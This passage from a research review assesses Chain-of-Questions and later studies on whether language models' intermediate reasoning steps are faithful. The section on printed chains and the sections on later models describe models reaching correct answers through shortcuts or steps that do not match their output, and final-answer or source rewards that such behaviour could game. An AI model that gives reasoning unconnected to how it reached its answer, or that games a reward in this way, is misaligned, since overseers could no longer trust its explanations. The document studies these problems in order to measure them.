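The sizes of the drops support the same conclusion. LongT5 lost 7.9 points as a plain single-step model and 7.0 with the decompositions added. The five versions of Chain-of-Questions that Zhu and colleagues tested on HotpotQA, including the one without the auxiliary tasks, lost between 1.0 and 3.4 points. The most natural interpretation is that working in steps keeps the drop small, while the auxiliary tasks keep the model accurate enough for the small drop to be useful. This is unconfirmed because nobody reports results for a single-step LongT5 that definitely had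 both tasks.

### What MAPO adds

MAPO, the reinforcement learning half of the training algorithm, contributes much less. With T5-Large, adding it to Hard-EM raised F1 by 0.9 on DROP and by 0.1 on DROP-CS, which is about one question on the 947-item test.

Differences this small can arise by chance. For their best DROP model, Zhu and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.5 on the original test and 0.8 on the altered one. If single runs of the other versions vary as much, two runs of the very same method would differ by about 0.6 and 0.9 points on average. The gain on DROP-CS is far below that, and the gain on DROP is not far above it. (A single run of T5-Large took 60 hours on an A100, a high-end processor for AI, so repeating every experiment would have been expensive.)

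The gains on HotpotQA are larger, 2.1 points on the original test and 1.2 on the altered one. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training the model to locate the answer may encourage it to choose phrases from the text as sub-answers, which is usually right. They also point out that the two paragraphs in HotpotQA are shorter than a DROP passage, so there are fewer phrases to choose from. Another possible reason is that lucky trajectories should be rarer on HotpotQA, because a wrong name as a sub-answer seldom leads to the right final answer. None of these explanations has been tested.

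On both benchmarks, MAPO helps more on the original questions than on the altered ones, so it slightly increases the drop and is not the source of the method's robustness. Beam search could bias the MAPO estimate, but this matters little in practice for DROP, because the method would score nearly as well there without MAPO.

### How much does it depend on annotated decompositions?

Annotators had decomposed only about a tenth of the training questions, 7,705 of 77,400 in DROP and 6,233 of 72,928 in HotpotQA. Zhu and colleagues call these human decompositions gold. For the remaining questions they used silver decompositions, written by a T5-Base parser trained on the gold ones for the same dataset. To test the method without any annotations for a dataset, they also trained parsers only on other datasets and called the resulting decompositions bronze. The bronze parser for DROP, for instance,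 was trained on HotpotQA and ComplexWebQuestions, a set of complex questions meant for web search.

| Decompositions used in training | DROP | DROP-CS | HotpotQA | HotpotQA-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 46.6 | 44.3 | 74.7 | 72.8 |
| Gold and silver | 74.4 | 63.8 | 85.1 | 83.2 |
| Bronze only | 69.1 | 59.8 | 84.9 | 81.5 |

The DROP scores here are for T5-Base, the smaller model. The gold decompositions gave by far the worst results, but this doesn't show that they are poor, because a model trained only on questions with gold decompositions sees a tenth as many questions and final answers. The last two rows make a cleaner comparison, since both cover the full training set. Training without annotations for the dataset lowers scores by 4 to 5 points on the two DROP tests and by less than 2 on the HotpotQA tests. Even with bronze decompositions, T5-Base scores 59.8 on DROP-CS, above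 the 55.3 of the single-step baseline in the first table, although T5-Base has the help of the calculator here.

This looks surprisingly good beside a later study, whose results might lead one to expect bronze decompositions to be useless. In *Generating Complex Question Decompositions in the Face of Distribution Shifts*, Han and Gardent (2025) trained three parsers, each on one dataset, and tested each on the other two. They measured exact match, the share of decompositions identical to the reference. In five of the six tests on an unfamiliar dataset, it was zero or about 1%. In the sixth it was 21.5%, compared with 87% for a parser trained on that dataset.

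But exact match is a harsh measure here, because a question can be split correctly in many different words. Even on familiar data, two of the three parsers matched the reference only 16% and 18% of the time. The datasets also use different formats. QDMR uses "return" instructions, while MuSiQue uses ordinary questions such as "Where did the Semitic Phoenicians settle?" A parser trained on QDMR would write that question as a "return" instruction and score zero, even though the sub-question is good.

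Han and Gardent's results show that exact match can be a poor guide to how well decompositions help a model answer questions. On HotpotQA questions, decompositions from OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the QDMR reference less than 2% of the time, against 18% for the parser trained on QDMR. But when Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, answered the sub-questions, it scored 65.8 F1 with GPT-4o's decompositions and 62.9 with the parser's. The gap was wider on MuSiQue, where it scored 63.8 and 58.6.

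Wording doesn't explain all of the collapse, though, because two more forgiving measures, one based on shared words and one on the structure of the steps, also got much worse on unfamiliar data. Han and Gardent did not test how well a model answers questions using the three parsers' decompositions of unfamiliar datasets. In their closest test, they trained two larger models on machine-written decompositions in the QDMR format and tested them on MuSiQue. Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions in both cases. Llama's decompositions led to 58.4 F1 after training, compared with 57.4 when it had only a few examples. Qwen 2.5 7B's led to 50.6 after training, compared with 58.0 without it. An unfamiliar format can therefore make answers much worse, but it doesn't always.

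The bronze experiment was an easier case in two ways. All its decompositions were in the QDMR format, so the parser had to handle new kinds of question but not a new way of writing the steps. Zhu and colleagues then trained the answering model on the parser's output and 77,400 correct final answers, so it could adjust to odd or clumsy sub-questions. The result suggests that someone with a new dataset could skip annotating decompositions if they have plenty of questions with known answers to train on. It doesn't show that a trained Chain-of-Questions model would work on a new dataset without further training. Zhu and colleagues leave that experiment to future work and suggest MuSiQue, which has questions of three and four steps, as one dataset to try.

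## Do the generated steps show sound reasoning, in this model and in later ones?

When Chain-of-Questions prints 1599, 1606 and 7 for the Pegu question, a reader could conclude that 7 is the right answer, that both years are right, and that the model got 7 from the years. But the answer can be right even if the years are wrong, since 1600 and 1607 also differ by 7. The model could also print the right years without using them to get the answer.

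The training reward depends only on the final answer. The years can be checked against the passage, but testing whether the model used them requires changing one, say to 1596, and seeing whether the answer becomes 10. On DROP, the calculator makes it likely that the answer depends to some extent on the steps, but the model still writes the final answer itself and could do so without using the calculator's result. On HotpotQA, there is no calculator to make this dependence likely.

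### Finding the right sentences

Zhu and colleagues suspect that sub-questions help the model reach "the right answer for the right reason", and they looked for signs of this on HotpotQA-ADV. When the first sub-question and sub-answer were added to the model's input for a second pass, its accuracy at picking the two supporting facts rose from 75.6% to 83.2%, which is almost a third fewer errors.

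One question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. On the first pass, the model correctly picked the sentence that names Shirley Temple in the role, but its second sentence came from a planted paragraph about someone else, who "served as Chief of treaty of the United States". The model then answered the first sub-question with "Shirley Temple", and with that name in its input, it picked the sentence from the paragraph about Temple that says she was Chief of Protocol.

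This is good evidence that working in steps helps the model find the right text. It is weaker evidence that the sub-answer causes the improvement, because the second pass also adds the sub-question, which might help on its own by singling out one part of the problem. Replacing Temple's name with another actress's would separate the two effects. Zhu and colleagues also average over all the two-step questions, so the figures don't show whether the model picks worse sentences after a wrong sub-answer.

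Even if the model always picked the right sentences, that would not show that its answers came from them. The part of the model that reads the input picks the sentences, and a different part writes the answer. The model could mark the sentence about the Chief of Protocol and still copy its answer from the planted paragraph.

### Seven printed chains

Zhu and colleagues print seven complete chains of sub-questions and sub-answers. They chose three by hand, including the Pegu one, and drew four at random. They do not report how often the sub-answers are right overall, so readers can judge the steps directly only from these seven chains.

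The most suspicious HotpotQA chain answers the question "Which airline partners with Gogo Inflight Internet and opened in 1984?" The first sub-question asks only which airline partners with Gogo, and the model answers "Virgin Atlantic". The second asks about Virgin Atlantic opening in 1984, and the model gives the same answer. According to the passage, 17 airlines partner with Gogo, and nothing in the first sub-question favours Virgin Atlantic over the other 16. The model may therefore have found the final answer first and used it to answer the first sub-question. Zhu and colleagues themselves suggest that the model took a shortcut here.

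One of the random chains also gives the final answer at the first step. The question asks which Japanese amusement ride company, described at length, built a ride called Bandit in 1988, and the model answers "TOGO" at both steps. Here TOGO is a correct answer to the first sub-question, because the description is enough to identify the company, and the second step only repeats the name. An early final answer can therefore mean either that the model skipped a step or that the question didn't need a second step.

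The chain from DROP-CS goes wrong in a different way. The passage follows the Jacobite army through England, to Carlisle, then Preston, then Manchester, then Derby. The question asks which cities the army went to before Manchester and Derby, and the model produces these steps:

1. Return cities they go before Manchester. (Preston)
2. Return cities they go before Derby. (Manchester)
3. Return the cities in both Preston and Manchester. (Preston)

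The last answer, "Preston", doesn't follow from the earlier steps, since a list containing only Preston and a list containing only Manchester have nothing in common. According to the passage, the first list should be Carlisle and Preston, and the second should be Carlisle, Preston and Manchester. The overlap should then be Carlisle and Preston, so the model's answer is partly right. The model may have gone back to the passage, or just copied the first city in the sub-question.

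Zhu and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to the QDMR data. "Cities they go before Manchester" looks like one step to someone who has seen only the question. Answering it from the passage takes several steps, because the reader has to find when the army reached Manchester and then find every city with an earlier date. The human decomposition at least had separate steps for the dates.

The steps in the other three random chains are also sound. Two are subtractions from DROP, such as 49,129 people minus 21,779 housing units, and the third identifies Glacier National Park and then what the park contains. Counting TOGO, all four random chains have sub-answers that fit. That is encouraging, but four chains are too few to estimate the overall rate well. If only half of all chains were sound, four random ones would still all be sound one time in 16. All four also come from the original tests,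 and the only chain from an altered test is the Jacobite one.

A small experiment with GPT-3.5 suggests that steps matter less on HotpotQA than on DROP. When Zhu and colleagues removed the instruction to think step by step, the model's F1 fell by about 8 points on DROP and 2 on HotpotQA. They take this as a sign that HotpotQA has more questions that can be answered using shortcuts.

### Right answers with wrong steps in later models

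Later work measures how often a model gets the whole question right but part of it wrong. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) asked Llama-2-13B, a model from 2023, 1,000 HotpotQA questions and the two sub-questions of each. It answered 52% of the full questions correctly, but in about a fifth of those cases it got at least one sub-question wrong. For earlier models trained on HotpotQA, that share was close to half. Llama more often failed in the opposite way, answering both sub-questions correctly but the full question wrongly for 25% of all questions. But Bhuiya and colleagues asked the sub-questions separately, so the results don't show which steps the model took when it answered the full question.

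*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) describes a case in which an unnamed language model answered a two-step question correctly but failed to answer the first step. The model was asked which county the racing driver Mark Dismore's birthplace is in. In one paragraph, Greenfield was described as the county seat of Hancock County, Indiana, and the model correctly answered "Hancock County". When asked where Dismore was born, it replied that the question was unanswerable. Yun and colleagues conclude that it had matched the word "county". The answer could also have come from its training data, but in either case the model didn't work from a birthplace it could name.

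*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for judging reasoning one step at a time, reports that 49.5% of the reasoning traces with at least one unfaithful step still ended in the correct answer. For traces on multistep reading questions, the figure was 51.6%. A reward for the final answer would therefore have reinforced about half of the flawed traces. These figures don't show what share of all correct answers rest on an unfaithful step, because that also depends on how many traces have no unfaithful steps and how often those succeed.

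### Changing the facts and adding false trails

A model that follows the steps should still answer correctly after someone changes a fact. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) tested this in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, using the DROP contrast sets. o3-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in January 2025, scored 84.3 F1 on the original questions but got every item right in only 53.5% of the groups. Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024, scored 70.9 F1 and got every item right in 35.5% of the groups.

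The 53.5% is more comparable to the 39% of groups that MTMSN, the older DROP model, answered correctly. It can't be compared with the 67.9 F1 of Chain-of-Questions on DROP-CS, because F1 is an average over single items, while the group measure requires every answer in a group to score above 0.8. If a model gets two items in a group of three exactly right and the third completely wrong, its average F1 is 67 and its group score is 0.

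Some of the gap between 84.3 and 53.5 arises because a model must get every item in a group right. Groups average about two and a half items, counting the original, so a model that got each item right 84% of the time, with independent errors, would complete roughly 65% of them. The remaining shortfall suggests that the edited items were harder for o3-mini, whether because the edits broke shortcuts or because they required longer reasoning.

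Yun and colleagues made two changes to questions from MuSiQue, which supplies the correct sub-answers. First, a language model replaced each sub-answer with an invented one and rewrote the paragraphs to match, so that remembered facts no longer helped. Then it added false trails, which are chains of paragraphs that resemble the correct chain but branch off at different steps and end in a wrong answer of the same type. A question with four steps gets four such trails. The F1 scores separate the two effects:

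| Paragraphs given to the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Qwen2.5-7B (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Original facts | 74.0 | 47.4 |
| Invented facts | 62.0 | 31.2 |
| Invented facts and false trails | 57.3 | 25.2 |

For both models, invented facts account for over 70% of the total drop in score. Yun and colleagues told the models to use only the supplied text, and a model that did so should score equally well whether a town in the text is real or invented. The drop from invented facts therefore suggests that part of the original score came from memory. Poor rewriting could also have made some questions harder or impossible, and Yun and colleagues give no human score to rule this out.

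The false trails look like the lesser problem, but how much they lower Gemini's score is less certain. In the main results, its score with both invented facts and false trails is 53.9, not 57.3, and Yun and colleagues don't explain the difference. With the lower figure, the trails would lower the score by 8.1 points instead of 4.7. Yun and colleagues also tested the trails only in combination with invented facts. With real facts, a model might use its memory to reject a false trail, or it might read less carefully.

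Long chains remained hard in some newer tests too. *VAKRA* (2026) tested chains of calls to software tools, where each result determines the next call, and found that every model except GPT-5.5 lost over half its accuracy as the chains grew. Tool use is a different task from reading, and GPT-5.5's result suggests that later models may not share this weakness. The scores for o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from 2025 models, so they don't show the limit of what models could do by late 2026.

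### When the direct answer and the steps agree

QDMR also allows a check on reasoning that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. In *Operadic consistency*, Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026) ask a model the full question, then ask it the first sub-question, insert its answer into the second, and ask that. They then check whether the two final answers agree. For example, they asked Cogito v2.1, a 2025 model, whom the female star of *Gone with the Wind* was married to. Its direct answer was Clark Gable, her co-star. In steps, it identified Vivien Leigh and then named her two husbands, including Laurence Olivier, the expected answer, so the disagreement reflected an error in the direct answer.

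The test covered twelve models that answer without a long reasoning phase, including GPT-4o-mini (2024), DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025). The decompositions came from QDMR for DROP and HotpotQA, and from the datasets themselves for MuSiQue and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. Models whose two answers agreed more often were more accurate. The correlation r between agreement and accuracy was between 0.86 and 0.94 on the four datasets, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 means there is no linear relation.

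Such a correlation would arise even if the direct answers did not depend on the steps. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly both directly and through the steps, and the two results are independent, its two answers will agree on at least 64% of questions, because both will be correct that often. For a model that is right 40% of the time, that minimum is 16%. More accurate models give matching answers more often because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Bottman and colleagues state that their check does not test whether the written steps cause the direct answer.

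On individual questions, answering in steps can also help or hurt. When asked directly which mythology the birthplace of the sculptor Eutychides belongs to, Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered "Greek mythology". When it worked in steps, it found the city, Sicyon, but the second sub-question was only what Sicyon is "a part of", which led the model to answer with a region, Corinthia. On another question, the direct and step-by-step answers were both "Coastal mountains", which was marked wrong because the expected answer was "the Coast Range".

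The high correlation on DROP depends partly on how answers are scored. Bottman and colleagues count "five" and "5" as the same answer, which makes sense for numbers, and get an r of 0.86. With DROP's standard scorer, which treats them as different, r falls to 0.37, which could easily be chance with twelve models. On HotpotQA, the researchers gave the models no paragraphs, so that result is about recalling facts, not reading.

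The check still helps in deciding which answers to trust, because it improved predictions of which were correct even after Bottman and colleagues accounted for how much a model's answers varied when they repeated a question. Testing whether the steps cause an answer requires altering them. Bottman and colleagues cite 2023 work by Lanham and others, who cut written reasoning short or inserted mistakes and found that the effect on the final answer varied greatly between models and tasks.

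### Rewarding the evidence as well as the answer

If rewarding the final answer doesn't prevent bad steps, one remedy is to reward something earlier in the response. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, compared several remedies on eleven benchmarks with distracting text added. They tried a prompt designed to help models find information in long inputs, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They also tried reinforcement learning, first with a reward for the final answer alone, then with a second reward for quoting or paraphrasing the helpful source in the reasoning.

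The double reward gave all three trained models their best average. With distractors written to resemble the question, Qwen3-4B averaged 24.6 without training, 31.5 with the answer reward and 33.4 with both rewards. Fine-tuning lowered its average to 16.7. During training, the second reward also reduced the share of reasoning traces in which distractors misled the model. Lee and colleagues argue that rewarding only the answer cannot show whether a model used the text or its memory, a limitation the Chain-of-Questions reward shares.

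The averages hide a less tidy result on MuSiQue, the benchmark closest to HotpotQA. These are the scores there with the same kind of distractors:

| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 8.1 | 46.5 |
| Prompt | 22.0 | 13.1 | 52.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.2 | 7.1 | 22.9 |
| Answer reward | 22.4 | 34.3 | 50.3 |
| Answer and source rewards | 20.5 | 30.3 | 51.9 |

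Two of the three models did worse with the source reward added than with the answer reward alone, and the largest model did best with the prompt. In every column, both kinds of reinforcement learning still did better than using no remedy. The case for rewarding evidence is therefore weaker for multistep reading than across tasks in general.

The source reward has the same limitation as the supporting-fact task in Chain-of-Questions, because a model can earn the reward by quoting the right source even if its answer comes from somewhere else.
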